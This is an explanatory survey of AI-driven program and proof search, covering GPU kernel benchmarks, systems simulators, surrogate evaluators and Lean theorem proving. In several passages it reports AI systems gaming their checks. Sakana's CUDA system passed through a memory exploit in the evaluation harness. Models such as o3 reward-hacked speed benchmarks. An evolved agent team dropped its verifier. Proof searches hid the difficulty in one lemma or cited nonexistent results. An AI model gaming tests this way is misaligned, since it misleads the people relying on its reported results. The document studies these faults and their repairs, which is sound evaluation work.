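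Picking the best score favours programs whose measured times are too low by chance and designs whose simulated scores are too high. If a search times 1,000 equally fast programs with a random error of 2%, the lowest timing will be about 6.5% below the average. Averaging 25 runs of every program cuts this false gain to 1.3% but takes 25 times as long. Timing only the winner again takes less time and removes the bias.

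Some searches avoid the correctness problem by letting candidates make only choices that can't change the answer. *MILP-Evo* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) evolved rules that tell an optimization solver how to split a problem and which valid extra constraints to add. A bad rule slows the solver down, but the solver must still prove that its answer is the best. The score is the average solving time, and the search discards any candidate that fails on even one problem. The evolved rules were competitive with existing ones in several settings but not all.

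### AlphaEvolve inside Google

Borg assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processor cores are idle, no other job can use those cores. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing machines, and a simulator built from past workloads scored each version. Google put the winning version into production. In May 2025 Novikov and colleagues reported that it had been running for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. This figure is stronger evidence than a simulator's score because it comes from long use on real jobs.

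The 23% speed-up of a matrix multiplication routine cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The two figures are consistent if the routine accounts for about a twentieth of training time. In tests, AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used GPU kernel for language models, by up to 32.5%. Novikov and colleagues mention only future savings from this speed-up.

AlphaEvolve's removal of unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a chip faced a stricter check. Engineers had to verify that the new circuit still did the same job, much as an equivalence checker does for short programs. Google added the change to the design of an upcoming TPU, its own AI chip. Novikov and colleagues don't give the size of the saving.

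By May 2026, Novikov and colleagues were describing AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing TPUs. It had taken two days to find better rules for replacing data in a cache, a job that previously took people months. Google's Spanner database was writing 20% less data to storage for each request, and new compiler strategies had cut the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%.

Outside customers also reported gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4%, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the routes originally totalled about 144,000 kilometres a year, roughly what one or two long-distance lorries cover in that time. Novikov and colleagues do not explain how the companies measured these gains.

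### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write and evolve GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming graphics processors. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested it on KernelBench, a set of 250 neural-network tasks written in PyTorch. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, they reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's own code for 186 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times. A few appeared to be at least 50 times as fast. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim of speed-ups "as high as 10—100x".

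The harness checked each GPU kernel by comparing its output with PyTorch's. A reader who posts as main_horse tested some of the published kernels and found that this check had failed. In a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana credited main_horse and described a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let the system avoid the correctness check in some cases.

Such a fault can arise when a harness computes the right answer, frees the memory holding it, and then gives the same memory to the candidate for its output. A candidate that does nothing will then return the right answer almost instantly.

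Sakana made the harness stricter and promised a revised paper. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, a news report with a later update, quotes the company's apology for its "oversight". Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the true improvement was "closer to the 10% to 100% level" in preliminary results, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

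In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which tested a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with loopholes. Some GPU kernels had passed KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

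A few false results can dominate an average speedup. If 245 tasks run 1.5 times as fast and five falsely appear to run 100 times as fast, the average is about 3.5, but the median is still 1.5.

### Faults in tests of GPU kernels

Lange and colleagues report that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found problems in about 40 of KernelBench's tasks. The table lists general types of fault in such tests, with a simple example of each.

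| Fault | How a bad candidate can pass | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped work | The right output is always close to zero, so returning zeros is within the tolerance | Use inputs that give large, varied outputs |
| Reused outputs | The candidate returns an answer that an earlier calculation left in memory | Clear the memory and change the inputs before each run |
| Mistimed runs | The clock stops before the graphics processor has finished | Wait for all the work to finish |
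| Weak tests | The code works only for the one input size or set of weights in the test | Test many sizes, weights and random seeds |

Timings can mislead even when no candidate program exploits them. The main processor takes time to start each GPU kernel, and starting a small kernel can take longer than running it. If starting takes 10 microseconds and running takes 5, doubling the kernel's speed cuts the total only from 15 microseconds to 12.5.

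Even a correct program can look more impressive than it is if the original code was wasteful. One of the tasks with a reported speed-up of at least 50 times was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which only scales each row of the other matrix. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, scaling the rows takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with about 69 billion for the general method. The shortcut is correct, but any programmer who noticed that the matrix was diagonal could have written it.

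Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which varies the inputs and starting weights and measures time in several ways. On its tasks, their system ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch when computing a network's output, but gained less on the calculations used in training. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* reports an average speed-up of 1.56 times over PyTorch's own compiler on KernelBench's 100 simplest tasks.

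Language models exploit other speed tests as well. METR found that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the test environment in its research-engineering benchmark. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes speeding up a training script as the benchmark's most exploitable task. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* found the same behaviour in GSO, a benchmark of realistic code-optimization tasks. One safeguard is to score finished programs on a second set of tests the agent never sees, as *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* did for thousands of runs by three leading models.

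### Systems research at Berkeley

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that research on computer systems is well suited to automated search. Researchers often already have a simulator, and the code to improve, such as a scheduler, is usually short. Basic correctness is easy to test, for example by checking that a load balancer assigns every job or that a router forwards every packet.

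The group at the University of California, Berkeley, tried OpenEvolve on 11 problems. One was balancing the load in language models made of many "experts", parts that handle different pieces of text. Some experts get more work than others, so a program has to distribute them across the graphics processors to even out the load, and redistribute them whenever the load changes.

Suppose six experts with loads of 9, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2 are divided among three processors. Assigning the first three in order and the next three in reverse gives each processor a load of 11 (9 + 2, 8 + 3 and 6 + 5). Assigning both rounds in the same order gives loads of 14, 11 and 8. On the group's test, a published program that places experts one at a time took 540 milliseconds, and an unpublished program from a leading AI lab that used the back-and-forth pattern took 19.6 milliseconds. OpenEvolve found the same pattern,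 and its program took 3.7 milliseconds with equally good balance.

In *Let the Barbarians In* (December 2025), Cheng, Liu and colleagues compared three open systems, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, on ten problems. They ran each system three times with each of two language models, which gave six average scores per problem. The table compares the best of these six averages with the human design's score.

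| Problem | Best average against the human design |
|---|---|
| Controlling network congestion | 67% better |
| Ordering database transactions | 56% better |
| Placing models on graphics processors | 20% better |
| Repairing faulty network measurements | 16% better |
| Scheduling on cheap, interruptible machines in several regions | 14% cheaper |
| The same in one region | 6% cheaper |
| Balancing experts | 6% better |
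| Reordering tables for language models | 5% better |
| Sending data between clouds | 10% dearer |
| Organising a team of AI agents | 12% worse |

Each search took at most eight hours and $30, so eight wins out of ten is a good result. But picking the best of six averages makes the searches look better, and some of the human designs were easy to beat. The transaction rule, for example, was made for a setting where the program must set the order quickly and with limited information, while the evolved program could use information about the whole batch. ShinkaEvolve's best program for balancing experts took 1.51 milliseconds, 13 times as fast as the lab's, but its average score over three runs was below the lab's.

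The searches also tended to overfit. Scheduling rules evolved on one pattern of machine availability did worse on others. In its main experiments on this problem, the group therefore used 30% of the recorded patterns during the search and the full set for the final score.

The clearest exploit involved the team of AI agents that wrote software together. The score counted several kinds of failure, including failures to verify the work. The first two searches raised the share of successful programs from 40% to 47% and 53%. The third search could also change the number and types of agents, and it removed the agent that verified the work. This left no verification failures to count, but the success rate fell to 30%.

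The weights in a score can cause similar trouble even without a bug. The October score for reordering tables gave equal weight to the share of text that the model could reuse and to 1/(1 + running time in seconds). Cutting the running time from three seconds to one would therefore raise the score as much as increasing the reusable share by 25 percentage points. With the December weights of 95% for reuse and 5% for running time, the same cut would raise the score as much as a 1.3-point increase in the reusable share.

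Most of these gains have also been shown only in simulators. In the transaction simulator, every operation takes the same time, but a real database sometimes has to wait for a disk.

### When each test takes hours

A search can run 100 tests in an afternoon only if each takes at most a few minutes. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares checking times in different fields. AlphaEvolve's 48-product scheme takes about 0.7 milliseconds to check, while a detailed simulation of a large data-centre network takes 11 to 27 hours. An early estimate of a battery's lifetime requires charging and discharging a real cell for about four days, which is half a billion times as long as checking the scheme.

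Like AlphaEvolve, GEPA can give new programs a small test before the full one. Cheng and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with a rough formula, then using increasingly detailed simulators, and finally the real system. Lange and colleagues used language models as the first stage, because compiling a GPU kernel takes at least a minute. The models checked for three kinds of error with 73% to 82% accuracy, and the four best-rated of every eight proposals were then tested on the hardware. Errors at this stage can waste a test on a bad program or discard a good one.

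Another approach is to train a substitute evaluator on past results and use it to score new candidates, but its scores can be misleading. Liu and colleagues trained one on variants close to a natural fluorescent protein, then searched more widely without updating it. The predicted scores rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

The earlier model of selection errors, in which quality has a standard deviation of 1, can be used to compare two ways of dividing testing time. Suppose a project has 1,000 hours and each real test takes ten. If it tests 100 random candidates, the winner has an average quality of 2.5. It could instead use 500 hours to screen candidates with a substitute that takes a minute each, then use the other 500 for real tests of the top 50.

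| Method | Candidates scored | Real tests | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tests only | 100 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Substitute with errors as large as the differences in quality | 30,000 | 50 | 3.9 |
| The same, but one candidate in 500 gains 20 points from a bug | 30,000 | 50 | 2.2 |

The noisy substitute helps. With the bug, however, about 60 exploits fill all 50 places, leaving the project worse off than with no substitute. The project could avoid this by testing a few of the top candidates first and correcting the substitute before continuing.

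Janus automates that correction. Language models write both the candidate programs and the substitute evaluators, which are short programs with equations and adjustable numbers. Janus fits the numbers to results from real tests and keeps the evaluators that best identify the top candidates. It gives more weight to evaluators whose recent recommendations did well, and sometimes sends an unranked candidate to a real test in case all the evaluators are wrong. Only programs that pass a real test can become parents of new candidates.

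Liu and colleagues compared Janus with an ordinary search on five problems. The table shows how many real tests each method needed to reach 99% of the ordinary search's final improvement.

| Problem | Ordinary search | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 82 | 32 |
| Managing network queues | 222 | 100 |
| Separating two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
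| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving was 59.1%. Liu and colleagues tried two problems without introducing new evaluators during the search, and the final improvement was 13% smaller for network queues and 34% smaller for separating light.

Janus also needs more computing for its language models. In the light problem, it processed about 4.5 times as much text per real test, and nearly four times as much overall because it ran eight fewer tests. Saving those tests is worth the extra computing if each takes ten hours, but not if each takes seconds.

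The "real" tests in all five problems, including the battery problem, were simulations. Janus can correct a substitute whose results differ from the simulator's, but it cannot detect an error in the simulator itself.

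## Proof checkers as the test in automated proof search, 2024 to 2026

A search that uses a proof checker cannot exploit lucky timings or simulated physics, but somebody has to write both the theorem and the proof in a formal language.

### A three-line proof in Lean

This Lean code states and proves that the number after an odd number is even:

```
theorem next_is_even (n : ℕ) (h : ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1) :
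    ∃ m, n + 1 = 2 * m := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  use k + 1
  omega
```

The first two lines are the statement. ℕ means the whole numbers from zero up and ∃ means "there exists", so *h* is the assumption that *n* is odd. The three lines after `by` are tactics, commands that each change what is left to prove, which Lean shows in a goal state. In his slides, Lean's creator, de Moura (2025), describes proving a theorem as an interactive game with the goal state as its board.

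| After | Known | Left to prove |
|---|---|---|
| start | some *k* has *n* = 2*k* + 1 | some *m* has *n* + 1 = 2*m* |
| obtain | *n* = 2*k* + 1 | some *m* has *n* + 1 = 2*m* |
| use | *n* = 2*k* + 1 | *n* + 1 = 2(*k* + 1) |
| omega | | nothing |

The first tactic names the number *k*, and the second supplies *k* + 1 as *m*. The third, omega, is a small program that solves simple whole-number arithmetic problems.

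A search program treats each goal state as a position in a game and each tactic as a move. Lean immediately rejects illegal moves, such as offering *h* itself as the proof, but a legal move can still lead to a dead end. For example, the tactic `use k + 2` is legal but leaves the goal *n* + 1 = 2(*k* + 2), which is false. The only sign of this is that nothing the program tries closes the goal.

Together, the tactics build a proof term, a single expression that contains the number *k* + 1 and a full derivation of the last equation. Lean treats a statement as a type, much as "whole number" is a type, and a proof as an object of that type. The proof kernel works out the term's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement. The kernel checks the derivation that omega produces, so a bug in omega would not matter much.

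Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that closes any goal without proving it. A file with `sorry` in it still compiles, so an author can write the outline of a proof first and fill the gaps later.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game, much as AlphaTensor did with multiplying matrices. A neural network suggests tactics, and a tree search follows the promising ones until a branch has no goals left to prove.

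The network needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated a large collection of problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, and the network learned from the proofs that the kernel accepted. Bad translations did little harm, because the kernel could still correctly check proofs of the translated statements. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof also kept training during the test on variants of the problem it was trying to solve.

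At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that a system called Aristotle reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, and that two others each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

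### AlphaProof Nexus

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) worked on open problems rather than competition problems, which have known solutions. Their new system, AlphaProof Nexus, relies mainly on a general language model. The model gets a Lean file with the target theorem and `sorry` in place of a proof. It reasons in ordinary language, edits the file and reads Lean's error messages. If the proof still has gaps at the end of an episode, the model adds a comment recording its findings, and the next episode starts from that file.

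In the full version, the model can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. A disproof is useful because it exposes a dead end that Lean would have allowed.

The team ran the full version on all 353 problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators that were still open and had a Lean statement in a public repository. The system solved nine, two of which had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The OEIS set was less representative, because Gemini had picked 500 conjectures from 2,649 for being interesting, not famous and good candidates for automated proving. Eight of the 500 later dropped out for technical reasons.

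Each Erdős solution cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the 344 failures. If every search had cost only $300, the total would be about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved problem.

A basic version, without AlphaProof or sharing between attempts, later also solved all nine problems. It cost two to five times as much as the full version on two of them, but about half as much on most of the others. AlphaProof alone solved none. The test included only problems that the full version had already solved, so it could not show whether the basic version could solve any that the full version had missed.

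In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 conjectures to newer general models with a few simple tools and a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus. The average cost of a success was about $10 for both systems. If Opus used the full $50 on each conjecture it failed to settle, its cost counting failures was about $127 per settled conjecture. Many of these problems had probably received little attention, since the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no references for 47% of them.

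### Partial credit from a yes-or-no check

Evolutionary search relies on small improvements in a score, but a proof checker's kernel only accepts or rejects a proof, so a proof with one gap scores no better than one that is entirely wrong. Dividing the theorem into lemmas makes partial progress measurable, because the kernel can check each lemma separately.

Suppose a proof needs 20 lemmas and the proposer proves each one correctly half the time. If the checker checks only complete proofs, about one attempt in a million succeeds. If it checks each lemma separately and keeps those that pass, the whole proof takes about 40 lemma attempts. This assumes somebody has already found the right 20 lemmas, which is often the hard part.

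Tsoukalas and colleagues show how this worked on one of the nine Erdős problems. The problem concerns all sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question, open since 1996, was whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to *N* for all sufficiently large *N*.

The model guessed that they do not and wrote an outline with four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes but failed on the fourth, which contained the main difficulty. The model then split the fourth into new lemmas, which state that some powers of 3 lie close to powers of 4 and that the sums have gaps there.

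For example, the largest number of the first kind below 243 = 3^5 is 121, and the largest of the second kind below 256 = 4^4 is 85. Every sum is therefore at most 206 or at least 243. The full proof repeatedly thins out the sums in this way. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest in under three minutes.

Other systems also work from outlines. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes one, Hilbert, that keeps splitting goals into smaller ones.

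AlphaProof Nexus had a cheaper language model compare unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and turned the results into ratings like those of chess players. Counting finished lemmas would have been a poor measure, since proving nine easy lemmas out of ten may amount to no progress. The search built on the highest-rated proofs. On problems the system failed to solve, the top-rated attempts often left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the theorem, despite instructions against this. Some relied on "known results" that do not exist. Both flaws exploited the rating, but they could only waste time, because the kernel still had to accept a file without `sorry`.

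### Three large proofs in the autumn of 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete Lean version, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. By contrast, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture has 500,000 lines and took about 20 years of human work, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

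The agents' first attempts had failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, describes as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could see which ones were ready to prove. To use a theorem, an agent needed only its statement, which the platform kept in a separate file from the proof. It didn't have to read or trust the other agent's argument, because a faulty proof would not compile.

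In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) reports a second run with 1,000 agents but without Prove2Me. It took 28.7 hours and produced a proof one-seventh as long. These agents had a head start because they received a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first run.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled the first version and confirmed it. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" from the formalization about the theorem, which they already believed. He was impressed instead that AI could translate thousands of pages of published mathematics in 11 days.

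In October the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, and the original proof takes up about 15,000 pages. The statement of the theorem is much harder to read than that of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library of Lean code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement needs. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit no general family.

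The third proof was of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved before. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only at complex numbers whose real part is ½. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, consisting of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

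The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the files, and two independent programs had confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the expert-vetted version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Lean's own kernel and several independent kernels had also accepted the proof. The kernels read an exported copy with no executable code, so nothing hidden in the source files could interfere with them.

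*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. Every file compiled, the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and two kernels accepted it.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran six kernels on it, and all accepted it. An edition laid out for easier reading has 300,000 lines, so line counts are only a rough measure of a proof's length. The rewriting shows that a kernel is also useful after a proof is complete. A search can shorten the proof step by step, using its length as a score, while the kernel rejects any cut that breaks the argument.

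### What it costs to check a huge proof

Compiling a Lean file takes more work than checking the resulting proofs. The compiler runs every tactic, and many tactics perform small searches, while the kernel only checks the finished proof terms. The table compares some of the largest jobs.

| Job | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Check all of Mathlib (2.5 million lines) with the con-leche kernel | 8 threads | about 100 seconds |
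| Check the 17-million-line Riemann proof with con-leche | 64 threads | 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| The same with the nanoda kernel | 80 threads | 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| Compile the 13-million-line Fermat proof | 96 cores, 500 gigabytes of memory | nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib |

The Mathlib figure is from *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), and the Riemann figures are from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Con-leche took about 3.5 thread-hours to check the Riemann proof, and nanoda took about 37. Memory can be a tighter limit than time. The exported proof fills 61.6 gigabytes. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him a larger one.

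A proof's fame is a poor guide to how much computing it needs. Another Lean project verified the Riemann hypothesis only for zeros up to height 10^8, of which there are about 250 million. theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on the social network Mathstodon that the build took more than 240,000 processor-hours on a supercomputer, or about three and a half processor-seconds per zero. Alpöge's proof covers all of the infinitely many zeros, and people compiled and checked it within a day. Proofs that work through cases one by one, like Tomar's lower bound for 3×3 matrices, need more computing.

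De Moura warns that the current way of running external kernels will not scale to the proposed libraries of a billion lines or more. One remedy is incremental checking, in which a kernel doesn't repeat work it has already done.

### What people still have to do

The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came without a paper like Wiles's on Fermat's Last Theorem, which readers can consult to learn why the theorem is true. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Scott Aaronson expected that distilling the proof's ideas would take years.

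Mathematicians immediately began working through the announced proof, with help from AI. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the Lean code. Two days after the announcement, and one day after the kernels had accepted the entire proof, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft in the style of ordinary number theory. The draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further claims, none of which it fully proves.

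## Formal statements that do not say what was meant, 2025 to 2026

Readers of the Riemann proof could compare its theorem with a statement in Mathlib that experts had already vetted, but most theorems have no vetted formal version. Lean's kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, which may differ from what the author meant.

On Xena, Buzzard gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean statement is that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* ≠ *c*^*n* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean lets people write false statements, but no proof of it will compile. Requiring *a* and *b* to be positive fixes the statement. Requiring only *c* to be positive would not, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

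A wrong statement can also make a false claim provable. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at 0 and 2 − 3 = 0. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found this fault in FormalMath, a set of 5,560 problems for testing automated provers. One problem compares two sets of numbers, where *a* and *b* run through 1, 2, 3 and so on:

| Formula | Values |
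|---|---|
| *a*² + 1 | 2, 5, 10, 17, … |
| *b*² − 4*b* + 5, ordinary arithmetic | 2, 1, 2, 5, 10, 17, … |
| *b*² − 4*b* + 5, Lean's natural numbers | 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 17, … |

The task is to prove that the second set strictly contains the first, which is true in ordinary arithmetic because the second set also contains 1. In the Lean version, the second set lacks both 1 and 2, so the claim is false. The reverse claim, that the first set contains the second, is false in ordinary arithmetic but provable in Lean.

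### Problems that become too easy or impossible

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hypothesis | Prove that the midpoints between 997 points include at least 1,991 different ones, without requiring the points to differ | Impossible, since all the points may coincide |
| Contradictory hypotheses | Assume that no number below *N* is a period of a repeating word, with 0 included | Too easy, since 0 counts as a period of every word and anything follows from a contradiction |
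| Dropped part | Prove an inequality, without determining when the two sides are equal | Too easy |
| Wrong domain | Use natural numbers where the problem needs negative ones | Either |
| Division by zero, which Lean defines as 0 | Prove that some number has the reciprocal 0 | Too easy, since 1/0 = 0 |
| The same | Prove that *x*/*x* = 1 for every *x* | Impossible, since 0/0 = 0 |

Omitting a condition can make a formal statement's assumptions contradictory. A FormalMath problem assumes that for every *n*, the terms *a*_*d* for all divisors *d* of *n* add up to 2^*n*. The original problem covers only positive *n*, but the Lean version includes 0. Lean gives 0 an empty list of divisors, so for *n* = 0 the assumption becomes 0 = 1, from which a prover can deduce any conclusion.

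Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that omissions typically make a problem easier. This is true when the omission is a goal or a condition on an object that the prover has to find. Dropping an assumption from a theorem makes it harder to prove, because the theorem then covers more cases and may be false in some of them. Dropping an assumption can also be harmless, as in their first example, a linear algebra exercise that omits the condition that a space is finite-dimensional. They call the condition essential, but the theorem holds without it because every subspace of a vector space has a complement.

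### An audit of five benchmarks

The audit covered miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Other researchers have copied, ported and corrected several of these, which brought the total to 13 variants with 10,318 problems. The audit counts each variant separately, so a fault that appears in four copies of a problem counts four times. Two of the miniF2F variants contain the same statements, divided differently into training and test sets.

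The checkers are Lean programs that look for risky patterns. When one finds a division, it tries to prove that the denominator isn't 0, and reports the division if it can't. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, but many were false alarms. On ProverBench, a second check by a language model removed 35% of the findings but no confirmed faults.

Machine-checkable certificates exist for 398 findings, showing for instance that a statement has a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. ProverBench accounts for 208 of these, although it has only 325 problems. Most of the 208 appear to be places where a file declares a statement as an axiom, which a prover could cite instead of proving it.

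Faulty statements can raise or lower provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were unprovable as written, after which DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. But the provers they tested had lower pass rates on ProofNet after repairs to statements that had been weaker than the textbook versions. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score does not show that a benchmark is sound.

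*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward a proof checker gives during training as "perfectly accurate". This is true only with respect to the formal statement. That was enough for training AlphaProof, but a benchmark score or a claimed discovery also requires the formal statement to express the intended theorem.

### Easier versions of Erdős problems

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, a proof system from the company Harmonic, on Erdős Problem 124. The problem starts with a set of bases, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(base − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of one number per base, where each number's digits in its base are all 0 or 1.

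Aristotle proved within hours that they do. List the powers of all the bases in order, starting with a 1 for each base: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, ... When the next power is *x*, the earlier powers of each base *d* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1), so the earlier powers of all the bases together add up to at least *x* − 1. Each entry is therefore at most one more than the sum of those before it, and a known result, Brown's criterion, implies that every positive whole number is a sum of different entries.

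Buzzard asked for someone to confirm the formal statement before people got excited. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the problem and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version, from a 1996 paper with three co-authors, requires each number to end in at least one zero. The list then contains no 1s, so Aristotle's argument fails at the first step.

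In a passage quoted on Hacker News, Terence Tao writes that Erdős left a key hypothesis out of Problem 124 in two of three papers, and that nobody noticed until Alexeev ran Aristotle. Bloom thinks Erdős may have miswritten the problem, but Erdős died in 1996 and can't confirm this. In May 2026 Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* still listed the harder version as a conjecture.

The Lean statement of Problem 480 mistakenly required *m* ≠ 0 instead of *n* ≠ 0. The mathematician John Baez reports that Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formalization.

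Erdős Problem 728 asks for numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *a* and *b* are each larger than a fixed fraction of *n*, and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by more than a given multiple of log *n*. In the original version, *a* = *b* = *n* is a solution for large *n*, because both products are then *n*!*n*!. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, gives a corrected version that also limits the excess to a larger multiple of log *n*. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved the problem in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first recognized case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem with no known earlier solution.

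Misread questions are also common in work that doesn't use Lean. In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia, a research agent that writes and checks proofs in ordinary language, on 700 Erdős problems. People graded 200 of its answers as definitely right or wrong. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 were technically correct but only 13 answered the question Erdős meant. In most of the other 50 cases, Aletheia misinterpreted a technical term that has several valid meanings. A few problems were misstated on the website that lists them or in Erdős's own papers.

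### Lean code without the main theorem

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. According to Buzzard's post on Xena, about 290 results had Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

Buzzard adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. His impression is that the company released the papers before some of the formalizations were complete. He had no reason to expect problems with the remaining 250 or so, but as of 12 November nobody had systematically compared the statements.

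### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

A Lean proof can prove the right theorem and still differ from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when a smooth force acts on an initially smooth flow. It published a long paper and a Lean proof. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

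Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that Lean code of this kind shows that a theorem is correct. They argue that it doesn't show that the written proof is correct, because the Lean proof differs from the written one. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

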